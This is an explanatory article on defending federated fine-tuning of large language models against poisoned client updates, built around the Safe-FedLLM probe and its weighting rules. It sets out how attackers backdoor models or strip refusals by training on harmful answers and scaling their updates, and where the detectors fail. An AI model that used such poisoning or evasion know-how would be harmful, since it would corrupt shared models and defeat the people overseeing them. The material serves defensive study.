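# Detecting poisoned training updates with small classifiers (probes)

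## What is a poisoned contribution, and what does the server see of it?

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the weights, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since the messages and photos on a phone are useful training data but also private. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) cites two deployments, next-word prediction in Google's keyboard app Gboard and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

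This privacy also means that the server cannot check how a client produced its update. A client that wants to damage the shared model, or plant something in it, can send a poisoned update, which the server may then average in with the rest. One family of defences trains a small classifier, called a probe, on examples of honest and poisoned updates. The server uses the probe's score to reject a suspicious update or give it less weight. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of this kind for large language models and also measures what happens without one.

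### One round of training

The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the weights $w_t$. It picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them these weights. Each chosen client $k$ runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several steps, and arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages the results, and each client counts in proportion to its data:

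$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that the chosen clients hold in total, and $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is client $k$'s update. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

The formula does not limit how much a single update can change the average. For example, suppose three clients have equal amounts of data. Two honest updates raise a weight by 0.2 and 0.1, and a poisoned one lowers it by 0.9. The average update then lowers the weight by 0.2, even though two of the three clients raised it.

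### When only an adapter travels

A large language model has billions of weights, too many for most clients to train or to send back every round. Federated work on such models therefore commonly relies on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for fine-tuning in general. LoRA freezes each pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a change of restricted form:

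$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times m}$$

The rank $r$ is small, so $A$ and $B$ hold far fewer numbers than the full matrix, for example 65,536 instead of 16.8 million for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the product $BA$ is zero and the adapter at first changes nothing. Any nonzero values in $B$ after that come from training. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved fine-tuned model from 350 GB to 35 MB. The adapters in Safe-FedLLM's runs on Llama3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, have 3.41 million trainable parameters, about 0.04% of the model.

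In federated LoRA, each client sends only its matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$. If the server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, the product of those averages is generally not the average of the clients' weight changes, as Waseem, Tastan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PreLort*. For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one client has $A = B = 1$ while another has $A = B = -1$. Both clients have learned the same change, $BA = 1$, but the averages of $A$ and $B$ are both zero, so the shared model does not change.

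With full matrices, the product of the averages contains cross terms $B_i A_j$, in which one client's $B$ multiplies another client's $A$. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the resulting error compounds from round to round. In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026), the server instead multiplies each client's pair first, averages the products, and compresses the average back to rank $r$. When the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately, a poisoned $B_i$ also multiplies the honest clients' $A_j$, so its effect is not confined to the attacker's own adapter.

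### What poison is for, and how it gets in

Some attackers only want the shared model to make more errors indiscriminately across many inputs. Cao and colleagues call this untargeted poisoning. It does harm, but any routine accuracy test will reveal it.

A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, and then it produces the attacker's output. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of an image classifier that labels every purple car a bird and a word predictor that completes certain sentences with the attacker's word. The trigger may be an artificial pattern that someone has to add to the input, or a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car's purple color.

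Another attack needs no trigger and targets a language model's refusal of dangerous requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) sorts training examples into normal data (an ordinary instruction with a helpful answer), aligned data (a harmful instruction with a harmless answer) and unaligned data (a harmful instruction with a harmful answer). Honest clients train on normal and aligned data, while malicious clients train on unaligned data, and the shared model gradually stops refusing, for every user. An attacker can easily get unaligned data by extracting it from public safety datasets such as BeaverTails, where human annotators have already marked the unsafe answers, or by having an off-the-shelf language model write it. Tao and colleagues tested Safe-FedLLM against this attack, so their results apply to harmful-answer training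 and much less directly to backdoors.

Attacks differ in method as well as goal. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training examples but otherwise follows the protocol. In model poisoning, it tampers with the update itself, for instance by multiplying it by a large factor so that its effect survives averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found model poisoning far more powerful. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, it reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor with 8 compromised clients, while data poisoning needed 400. Attackers can also combine the two methods. In one backdoor attack that Cao and colleagues describe, the malicious clients train on copies of their data with the trigger added and the label changed, then scale up the resulting update.

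Scaling makes an update unusually large, but data poisoning may leave no such sign, because the update comes from ordinary training. Ye and colleagues argue that training on harmful answers should be especially hard to detect, because helpful answers to ordinary questions and harmful answers to dangerous ones both teach the model to respond directly and in detail, without refusing. In a test with six honest and four malicious clients, they compared the directions of all the updates at round 100, saw no clusters, and concluded that the server can hardly distinguish the two kinds of client using the parameters alone. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled updates and reached the opposite conclusion, so it is disputed whether probes can detect this attack at all.

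### What the server can and cannot see

In the standard arrangement, the server has the model it sent out and receives each selected client's $A_k$ and $B_k$. It can keep a record of what each client sent in earlier rounds. It also has the combined model and can test it on its own prompts.

The server does not see the clients' training data and cannot verify how they trained. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker controls a compromised client's data, its learning rate and number of passes over the data, and the weights it submits, and may change all of these from one round to the next. The server may not know which client sent an update either. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that averaging does not require the source of an update, so clients could send theirs anonymously. A defence that keeps a record on each client rules out anonymous updates.

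However, the update can still reveal information about the data behind it. For a simple model that counts words, McMahan and colleagues note, the non-zero entries of a gradient (the direction in which training pushes the weights) can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Larger models also leak information this way, though less readily. Some systems address this privacy problem with secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. Probes depend on the same leakage, because they can classify an update only if it carries some trace of the data behind it.

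Honest updates also differ from one another. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are random draws from one common pool. Client data are usually non-IID because each person or institution has its own habits, so honest training moves the weights in different directions for different clients. A detector therefore has to distinguish poisoned updates from honest ones that are merely unusual.

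Suppose that ten clients submit updates, three of them poisoned, and that a detector gives each update a suspicion score between 0 and 1:

| Updates | Scores |
|---|---|
| Poisoned (3) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Honest (7) | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

The honest client that scored 0.7 has users who write only in Finnish, while the other clients' users write in English. If the server flags every update that scores above 0.6, it catches two of the three poisoned updates, a true positive rate (TPR) of 67%. It also flags the Finnish client's update, one of the seven honest ones, for a false positive rate (FPR) of 14%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 29%.

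The AUC (area under the curve) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned update scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The poisoned update scores higher in 19 of the 21 poisoned-honest pairs here, so the AUC is about 0.90. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

### What happens without a defence

Tao and colleagues simulated a federation of 10 clients with 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked 3 clients at random, and each trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for 10 steps. The honest clients trained on conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the malicious ones trained on harmful answers from BeaverTails. The server combined the updates with plain federated averaging.

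The table gives the results on Llama3.1-8B. The rule-based score comes from pattern matching on the model's answers to harmful requests, and MD-Judge is a language model that classifies the same answers as safe or unsafe. Higher scores mean safer answers on both. For the MT-Bench score, another language model rates the usefulness of the first answer in a conversation.

| Malicious clients | Rule-based safety | MD-Judge safety | MT-Bench, first turn |
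|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.77 | 75.77 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 60.77 | 20.77 | 3.18 |
| 30% | 51.73 | 14.81 | 3.18 |
| 40% | 43.27 | 7.31 | 3.28 |
| 50% | 45.77 | 7.69 | 3.34 |

Most of the damage already appears when 20% of clients are malicious. With two malicious clients among ten and three drawn per round, about 47% of rounds should include no malicious client, and only about 7% should have a malicious majority. The rule-based score still drops by 30 points, and the MD-Judge score by 55. Tao and colleagues report one figure per setting with no spread over repeated runs, so the slightly better safety at 50% than at 40% is probably noise.

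Usefulness, meanwhile, rises slightly, though from a base so low that it would be rash to credit the poison with an improvement. When the honest clients held WildChat, a different set of real conversations, the MT-Bench score did fall, from 4.17 to 3.78 at a 20% malicious share and 3.88 at 50%. On Qwen2.5-7B, with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails again, rule-based safety fell from 97.69 to 39.04 at a 50% malicious share, while usefulness stayed level (5.14 and 5.17). Ye and colleagues had found a similar pattern on the older Llama2-7B with 30% malicious clients, where safety fell from 82.88 to 49.81 and usefulness only from 4.19 to 4.14.

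A server that tested only the model's usefulness would have missed the attack in most of these runs, and could easily have attributed the small drops in the others to chance. Testing with harmful prompts would reveal the loss of safety but not which clients caused it, and would help against a backdoor only if a prompt happened to contain the trigger. To keep poison out of the model, the server has to act on the updates before merging them.

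### Where a defence fits in the round

The server should act after it receives the updates and before it averages them. In the earlier single-weight example, the honest updates were 0.2 and 0.1 and the poisoned one was −0.9.

Robust aggregation changes the averaging rule without identifying who sent a poisoned update. If the server takes the median instead of the mean, the weight moves by 0.1 however large the poisoned value is.

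An outlier filter compares the updates with one another and drops those that lie far from the rest. Here it discards −0.9 and averages the remaining updates, which gives 0.15. It relies on poisoned updates looking unusual and doesn't need examples of them.

A trained probe judges each update against what it learned earlier from labelled examples. Cao and colleagues describe the detection of malicious clients as, in essence, a binary classification problem, and a probe takes that literally. In Safe-FedLLM its output becomes a security factor $s_k$ between 0 and 1, which enters the average beside the amount of data:

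$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k s_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j s_j}\, \Delta_k$$

With factors of 1, 1 and 0.05 for the three clients, the weight moves by about 0.12.

All three defences cope with −0.9 because it is so far from the honest updates. If the poisoned update is instead 0.15, which lies between the honest ones, the median is the poisoned value itself and the outlier filter drops nothing. Ye and colleagues' account of harmful-answer training suggests that poisoned updates would fall among the honest ones in this way. A probe could still reduce the poisoned update's influence, but only if poison forms a pattern across many model weights that doesn't show in a single weight, and only if the probe learned to recognise that pattern from the labelled examples.

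## How does a probe turn an update into a decision?

A probe adds up small pieces of evidence from thousands of weights, so it can pick up a pattern that no single weight shows. The probe in Safe-FedLLM, called LoRA-Probe, gives each update a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the update looks more like the poisoned examples in the probe's training data. A separate rule then turns scores into a security factor, which sets how much each client's update counts in the average. Tao and colleagues tested three such rules, which can treat the same suspicious client very differently.

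### From the update to a score

LoRA-Probe ignores most of the update. It uses only the $B$ matrices in the first transformer layer. (A language model is a stack of these layers, 32 of them in Llama3.1-8B, and the first is the closest to the input text.) For each of these matrices the probe takes the change since the client began its local training:

$$\Delta B = B_{\text{now}} - B_{\text{start}}$$

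It flattens each change into a row of numbers and joins the rows, always in the same order, into one long vector $x$. It then divides $x$ by its own length and applies logistic regression:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad p = \sigma(a \cdot \tilde{x} + c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the score, $a$ is a vector with one weight for each number in $x$, and $c$ is an offset. Training on labelled updates sets $a$ and $c$ before the federation starts, and they stay fixed afterwards. If $p$ is at least 0.8, the probe classifies the update as malicious.

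Tao and colleagues don't list the weight matrices that carry adapters, but their figure of 3.41 million trainable parameters matches rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices (two of the matrices in each layer's attention mechanism) across all 32 layers. If those are the matrices used, $x$ has 40,960 numbers, about 1.2% of the adapter. After $x$ is divided by its length, a typical entry is only about 0.005, so the score depends on many entries shifting it in the same direction.

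#### Why the B matrices

Unlike $A$, $B$ holds only the results of training. Research on federated LoRA without attackers also suggests that $B$ is the more informative matrix. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) concludes that $A$ learns general knowledge and $B$ learns what is specific to a client. In *CF-LoRA*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a sentiment-classification dataset among 12 clients, which each trained a copy of the same initial adapter on RoBERTa-base, a small language model. The clients' $A$ matrices stayed close in direction, while their $B$ matrices moved further apart as the clients' data became more different.

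*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) disputes part of this explanation. In its experiments, the $A$ matrices look alike mainly because they start from the same random values, rather than because they have learned something in common. It agrees that $B$ matters more for what the clients learn, so the reason for choosing $B$ still holds. But all 12 clients in Yi and colleagues' experiment were honest, so $B$ also varies with ordinary differences in data. A probe has to find a direction that separates poison from that variation.

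The meaning of $B$ also depends on $A$. Suppose again that the matrices are single numbers, and that the weight needs to change by 0.5. If $A$ starts at 1, $B$ has to move to about 0.5, but if $A$ starts at −1, $B$ has to move to about −0.5. A probe that learned from the first case would misread the second. Tao and colleagues therefore give every client the same starting adapter, generated with the random seed they used for the probe's training examples. They acknowledge that this may be hard to guarantee in a real federation.

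It is less clear why Tao and colleagues chose the first layer. They write that they designed each component to maximise accuracy, but they report no comparison with deeper layers. Using a single layer does keep the probe small. With all 32 layers, $x$ would have about 1.3 million entries, and the probe would have to learn a weight for each.

#### Why unit length

Updates differ in size for harmless reasons. For instance, the change in $B$ usually grows over a client's ten local steps, so an early step gives a shorter vector than a late one. Dividing each vector by its length removes these differences and leaves only the direction.

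For example, suppose an update has two entries, $x = (3, 4)$. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\tilde{x} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The vectors $(30, 40)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$ point the same way and give the same $\tilde{x}$. If the probe has learned $a = (-2, 5)$ and $c = -1$, all three get a score of $\sigma(1.8)$, about 0.86, and the probe flags them all. Without the division, $(0.3, 0.4)$ would score only $\sigma(0.4)$, about 0.60, and would not be flagged. A client could then avoid detection by scaling down a poisoned update.

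The dot product $a \cdot \tilde{x}$ equals the length of $a$ times the cosine of the angle between the update and $a$. The probe therefore flags an update that points close enough to $a$, the direction it has learned to associate with poison.

The probe cannot detect an abnormally large update. A client that multiplies its update by ten, as in the scaling attacks that Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied, gets the same score as it would without scaling. The security factor reduces the client's weight but does not limit the size of its update. *FLARE* (2025), a defence that weights clients by reputation, clips any update longer than the round's median length down to that length before averaging. Safe-FedLLM's averaging formula has no such limit, although a server could easily add one.

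#### Why 0.8

With a threshold of 0.8, the server flags an update only when the probe's estimated odds of poison are at least four to one. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, this flags fewer honest clients but misses more poisoned updates. Tao and colleagues report that honest updates in their experiments typically scored below 0.8 and that malicious ones tended to score higher. The threshold therefore suits their models and datasets, but a server with different ones would need to check where its own scores fall.

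### From scores to a security factor

#### Client-Level: one score per round

The Client-Level rule uses the score of the client's final update in the round. It passes this score through a curve $g$ that Tao and colleagues call a two-stage sigmoid, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\big(k(p - 0.4)\big) & \text{if } p \le 0.8 \\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \sigma\big(k(p - 0.9)\big)\big] & \text{if } p > 0.8 \end{cases} \qquad\quad \hat{s} = 1 - g(p)$$

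The constant $k$ controls how steep the curve is, and Tao and colleagues set it to 10. The client's security factor is the average of $\hat{s}$ over every round it has joined so far.

The two stages are meant to keep moderately suspicious updates from losing too much weight. As the score rises from 0 to 0.8, $\hat{s}$ falls from 0.99 to 0.51. Just above 0.8 it drops abruptly to 0.37, then declines to 0.13 at a score of 1, so even an update scored as certainly malicious keeps some weight.

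Averaging over rounds protects an honest client from a single bad score, but it makes the rule slow to react. Suppose a client scores 0.3 in four rounds, which gives an $\hat{s}$ of 0.87 each time, and then sends a poisoned update that scores 0.97, which gives an $\hat{s}$ of 0.17. Its security factor falls only to 0.73.

#### Step-Level: a running count

The Step-Level rule applies the probe after each of the client's ten local steps. If $b_k$ of client $k$'s steps look benign and $m_k$ look malicious, the rule updates two running totals and takes their ratio:

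$$\alpha_k \leftarrow 0.95\,\alpha_k + b_k, \qquad \beta_k \leftarrow 0.95\,\beta_k + m_k, \qquad s_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_k + \beta_k}$$

Tao and colleagues give no starting values for the two totals. If both start at zero, the factor after the first round is the share of steps that were benign. Suppose a client has ten benign steps in its first round and ten malicious ones in its second. Then $\alpha_k$ is 9.5 and $\beta_k$ is 10 after the second round, so the factor falls from 1 to 0.49. After a third round with ten malicious steps, it falls to 0.32.

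The formula comes from a standard Bayesian method for estimating a probability from counts. A Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represents the current belief, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) had already weighted clients this way, but its counts of good and bad updates came from its own aggregation rule rather than a trained probe. The factor of 0.95 departs from the standard method by making older evidence count for less. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), which uses a similar formula for federated learning without a central server, describes the version with decay as a discounted count of evidence. It also measures uncertainty with $1/(\alpha+\beta)$, to distinguish new clients from those with a long record. Step-Level has no such measure, so a client can get the same factor after one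 round as another client gets after six.

The ten verdicts in a round also provide less evidence than ten independent verdicts would. Each $\Delta B$ is measured from the start of local training to the current step, so the change at step 6 includes the change at step 5. If the probe misclassifies a client at one step, it will probably misclassify it at the next.

An ordinary update contains only the final matrices, but Step-Level also needs the first-layer $B$ matrices from the nine earlier steps. Sending these would add roughly 11% to a client's upload if $x$ has 40,960 entries. The client could instead run the probe itself, but a malicious client could then report any score. Tao and colleagues don't specify which arrangement they intend. Client-Level avoids the problem because it needs only the final update.

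#### Shadow-Level: a steep penalty

For the Shadow-Level rule, each client trains a second LoRA adapter beside the real one. This shadow adapter never enters the shared model. It exists only for the probe to examine, and its purpose is to keep the probe's scores reliable as the shared model changes. The rule finds the share $\rho_k$ of the shadow adapter's ten steps that the probe flags, and sets

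$$s_k = (1 - \rho_k)^{7}$$

Tao and colleagues chose the exponent of 7, which makes the penalty very steep. Each round's factor depends on that round alone. Shadow-Level has the same practical difficulty as Step-Level, since the server needs the shadow adapter's intermediate steps. The server also has to trust that the client trained both adapters on the same data.

The table compares the factors from Step-Level and Shadow-Level for a client in its first round. The figures are calculated from the two formulas, not measured, and the Step-Level column assumes both totals start at zero.

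| Steps flagged, out of 10 | Step-Level factor | Shadow-Level factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

One flagged step reduces a client's factor by a tenth under Step-Level and by more than half under Shadow-Level. The larger reduction is useful if the probe rarely flags honest steps. If it flags one honest step in ten, the typical honest client loses half its factor, while a client that happens to have no flagged steps loses nothing.

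### The weighted average and skipped rounds

In the weighted average, a client's share is proportional to its security factor times its number of examples. Tao and colleagues give no numerical example, but the one below applies their formulas to invented scores. Three clients with equal amounts of data take part in their first round under the Client-Level rule, so there are no earlier rounds to average over.

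| Client | Score | $g$ | Security factor | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 52% |
| Honest, with unusual data | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 38% |
| Poisoned | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 10% |

The poisoned client's share falls from a third to about 10%. Even with a score of 1, it would keep a factor of 0.13 and a share of about 8%. The honest client with unusual data also loses weight, although its score is well under the threshold, because the curve starts reducing weights at scores far below 0.8.

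A poisoned update with a 10% share can still matter if it is large. In the earlier example, the honest updates raise a single weight by 0.2 and 0.1, and the poisoned one lowers it by 0.9. With the shares above, the weight rises by about 0.05. If the server dropped the poisoned update and kept the other two factors, the weight would rise by 0.16. The poisoned update's 10% share cancels about two thirds of the honest clients' progress on this weight. This is still far better than using the plain average, which lowers the weight by 0.2.

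Because the shares always add up to 100%, security factors only matter relative to one another. If a round selects only three clients, all malicious, and each gets a factor of 0.01, each update still makes up a third of the average, as if there were no defence. Safe-FedLLM therefore skips the round and leaves the shared model unchanged when the selected clients' mean security factor is below 0.2.

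If the server selects 3 of 10 clients per round, all three should be malicious in fewer than 1% of rounds when 3 of the 10 are malicious, and in about 8% when 5 are. Whether the server skips such a round depends on the rule. Under Client-Level, three poisoned updates that each score 1 in the first round have a mean factor of 0.13, so the server skips the round. But if each scores 0.9, still well above the threshold for a malicious update, the mean is 0.25 and the server averages all three at full strength. A client's factor falls below 0.2 only when its score exceeds about 0.94, and a good record from earlier rounds would raise the mean further.

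A malicious majority is more common than a round with no honest client. With 3 malicious clients among 10, the server selects exactly two of them in about one round in six. Suppose both score 1 and the honest client scores 0.3. Under Client-Level, the mean factor is 0.38, so the round goes ahead, and the two malicious clients together make up 24% of the average. Under Shadow-Level, if the probe flags every malicious step and no honest one, the average consists entirely of the honest client's update. However, a single wrongly flagged step would lower the honest client's factor to 0.48 and the mean to 0.16, and the server would skip the round, which keeps the shared model safe but prevents it from learning from the honest client.

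*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model unchanged in some rounds, but for a different reason. It compares each update with a record of earlier ones, and the server accepts no updates until that record covers enough clients.

### Excluding or down-weighting

*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a systematic review, distinguishes defences that filter out updates from defences that re-weight them. A server with a probe could drop every update that scores 0.8 or more, and it would then not need the three rules in Safe-FedLLM.

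*SABRE-FL* (2025) uses a trained classifier to exclude clients in a form of federated learning where clients tune a model's prompts rather than its weights. Each client submits embeddings, which are numerical representations of data, and its score is the share of them that the classifier marks as poisoned. The server then removes the $m$ clients with the highest scores, where $m$ is the assumed number of malicious clients in the round. The server doesn't have to tune a threshold, but it does need the right $m$. In a federation like that of Tao and colleagues, with 3 malicious clients among 10 and 3 selected per round, about 29% of rounds would contain no malicious client, and a server that always removed one client would discard an honest update in each of those rounds.

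Li and colleagues' defence also keeps or drops whole updates, but the number it drops can change from round to round. It uses no labelled examples. The server measures how far each client's changes to the model's normalization layers (which rescale the signals inside the model) deviate from the record, then tests whether the clients form one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group that deviates less. This defence works with the models that clients already return, whereas Step-Level and Shadow-Level need extra information.

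Exclusion completely removes a detected poisoned update, but it also removes an honest client's update that scores just above the threshold. Down-weighting reduces the harm from both missing a poisoned update and flagging an honest one. In the earlier example, three of the ten updates were poisoned, and the client with Finnish-speaking users scored 0.7. The table shows the share of the average that the poisoned updates and the Finnish client would get under different policies. These figures again come from arithmetic, assuming equal data and no earlier rounds.

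| Policy | Three poisoned updates together | Finnish client |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 30% | 10% |
| Drop scores of 0.6 or more | 14% | 0% |
| Drop scores of 0.8 or more | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Client-Level weights | 20% | 7% |

With these scores, dropping every update at 0.8 or above is the best policy on both counts, since it removes two of the three poisoned updates and keeps every honest one. The Client-Level rule leaves more poison in the average because it only multiplies those two updates by 0.51 and 0.25. But the 0.8 threshold works this well only because it happens to fall between the Finnish client's score and that of the poisoned update just above it. A threshold of 0.6 would drop the Finnish client, which has the only Finnish data in the round. The Client-Level rule is less sensitive to the exact scores, since a small shift usually changes a client's weight only a little, except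 across 0.8, where the curve jumps.

The choice between excluding clients and down-weighting them therefore depends on how well the probe separates honest clients from poisoned ones. If it almost never makes a mistake, down-weighting leaves poison in the model for little benefit. If honest and poisoned scores overlap, graded weights limit the damage from each error. Shadow-Level makes sense only with a very accurate probe because it is close to exclusion in practice, with five flagged steps out of ten cutting a client's factor to under 0.01.

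How long a penalty lasts also matters. *DROP* (2025) keeps a running penalty score for each client, so that an honest client flagged by mistake in a few rounds is not permanently excluded. The score cannot fall below zero, so a client cannot use earlier good behaviour to offset the penalty for a later attack. Client-Level lacks this safeguard, as the example of the client with four good rounds showed.

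Step-Level and Client-Level stop updating the security factors after round 20 because the probe becomes less reliable as training goes on, so a mistake can become permanent. In the experiments of Tao and colleagues, a client takes part in about six of those 20 rounds on average, and its factor then stays fixed for the remaining 80. An honest client with a low factor cannot recover, and a client that turns malicious in round 21 keeps the weight it had when it was honest. In a larger federation, most clients might never get a factor. With three clients per round, at most 60 can take part in the first 20 rounds, so at least 940 clients in a federation of 1,000 would have none.

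## What in the weights gives a poisoned update away?

A probe can only work if poisoned updates differ consistently from honest ones. Tao and colleagues based LoRA-Probe on a difference they had seen in a preliminary study of LoRA updates. Research on backdoored adapters gives a better idea of what such a difference might be and when it disappears.

### The separability assumption

Let $\phi(u)$ be the list of numbers that a probe reads from an update $u$. For LoRA-Probe, this is the normalised change in the first-layer $B$ matrices. The separability assumption is that some fixed weights $a$ and offset $c$ satisfy, for nearly every update,

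$$a \cdot \phi(u) + c > 0 \ \text{ if } u \text{ is poisoned}, \qquad a \cdot \phi(u) + c < 0 \ \text{ if } u \text{ is honest}$$

The server needs this to hold for the updates it will receive, not just for the labelled examples it used to find $a$ and $c$. A probe can separate one collection of updates perfectly and still fail on an attack, a dataset or a base model that the collection did not include. A test set from the same sources as the training set won't show this failure.

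### Why a backdoor should leave a concentrated change

The usual reason to expect poisoned and clean updates to differ is that a backdoor is a very simple rule: if the trigger appears, give the attacker's response. Ordinary training teaches many things at once, so it should spread its changes more widely.

Singular value decomposition makes this idea precise. It writes any change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms:

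$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each term responds to one input direction $v_i$ and pushes the matrix's output in one direction $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the term's strength. A change is concentrated if $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the other singular values. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies this to backdoors. If poisoned training has made certain hidden units push the model's output in one direction, the weight change should contain a strong term whose input direction corresponds to those units and whose output direction corresponds to that push.

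*TokenScanner* (2026), which looks for backdoors in LoRA adapters for image generators, derives a similar effect from the gradient. Every poisoned training example contains the same trigger token. The model's internal representation of that token has a part $\bar{h}$ that is the same in every example and a part $\epsilon_i$ that depends on the surrounding text. If $\delta_i$ is the error signal from example $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the trigger's contribution to the weights is roughly

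$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i (\bar{h} + \epsilon_i)^\top = -\eta \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\Big) \bar{h}^\top - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \epsilon_i^\top$$

The term with $\bar{h}$ has a single input direction. If the error signals are similar because the attacker always wants the same response, this term grows in proportion to the number of examples. The $\epsilon_i$ partly cancel. If the surrounding texts are unrelated, then after 100 examples the shared part has grown a hundredfold and the varying part only about tenfold. This derivation simplifies by treating gradient descent as acting on $\Delta W$ directly rather than on $A$ and $B$.

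There is some direct evidence that the largest terms hold newly learned behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the difference in weights between fine-tuned models and their base models, then checked whether the fine-tuned models' activations lined up with the top singular directions of that difference. This stopped up to 100% of attacks on backdoored models, with a false positive rate below 1%. However, their monitor checks inputs to a running model rather than updates.

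Clean training can also produce weight changes that stand out. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary. The token rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up came from the base model rather than from what the fine-tunes had learned. Khilar then scored each token by how far its measurement exceeded its average across a handful of clean fine-tunes. The method found nothing without this correction, but with it the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

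The argument for concentration also depends on the attack having a trigger. The harmful-answer attack that Tao and colleagues tested has none, so no repeated token builds up one dominant term. If LoRA-Probe separates such updates, it probably relies on some other difference between the malicious and honest clients' data.

Most tests of the separability assumption come from efforts to screen LoRA adapters shared on public hubs such as Hugging Face. The next three detectors all read adapters from complete training runs, not updates from a single federated round.

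### Twenty numbers per adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces an adapter to 20 numbers. The method computes $\Delta W = BA$ for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer, the 21st, and then calculates five statistics for each matrix. Four of these depend only on the singular values. The table defines them and applies them to two invented rank-4 adapters, one with singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 and the other with 9, 3, 3 and 1.

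| Statistic | Definition | Even adapter | Concentrated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | $\sigma_1$ | 5 | 9 |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$ | 10 | 10 |
| Energy share | $\sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Spectral entropy | $-\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$, with $\pi_j = \sigma_j / \sum_t \sigma_t$ | 1.39 | 1.12 |

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the change, which is the same for both adapters. The energy share and the spectral entropy measure how the change is distributed. A concentrated change has a high energy share and a low entropy. The fifth statistic is the kurtosis of the entries of $\Delta W$, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

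A logistic regression computes the score from the 20 numbers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate regression for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they had 400 benign adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets, and 100 poisoned ones. Half of the poisoned adapters had the rare token "cf" as their trigger and half had the phrase "Important update:". The share of poisoned examples in each poisoned adapter's training data was 1%, 3% or 5%. The researchers trained each regression on 80% of this calibration set and used the rest to choose the threshold. The test set had another 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters.

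The detector made no mistakes on any of the three models, but each statistic on its own was much less accurate. The table gives each statistic's AUC on the calibration set, averaged over the four attention matrices.

| Base model | Top singular value | Frobenius norm | Energy share | Spectral entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
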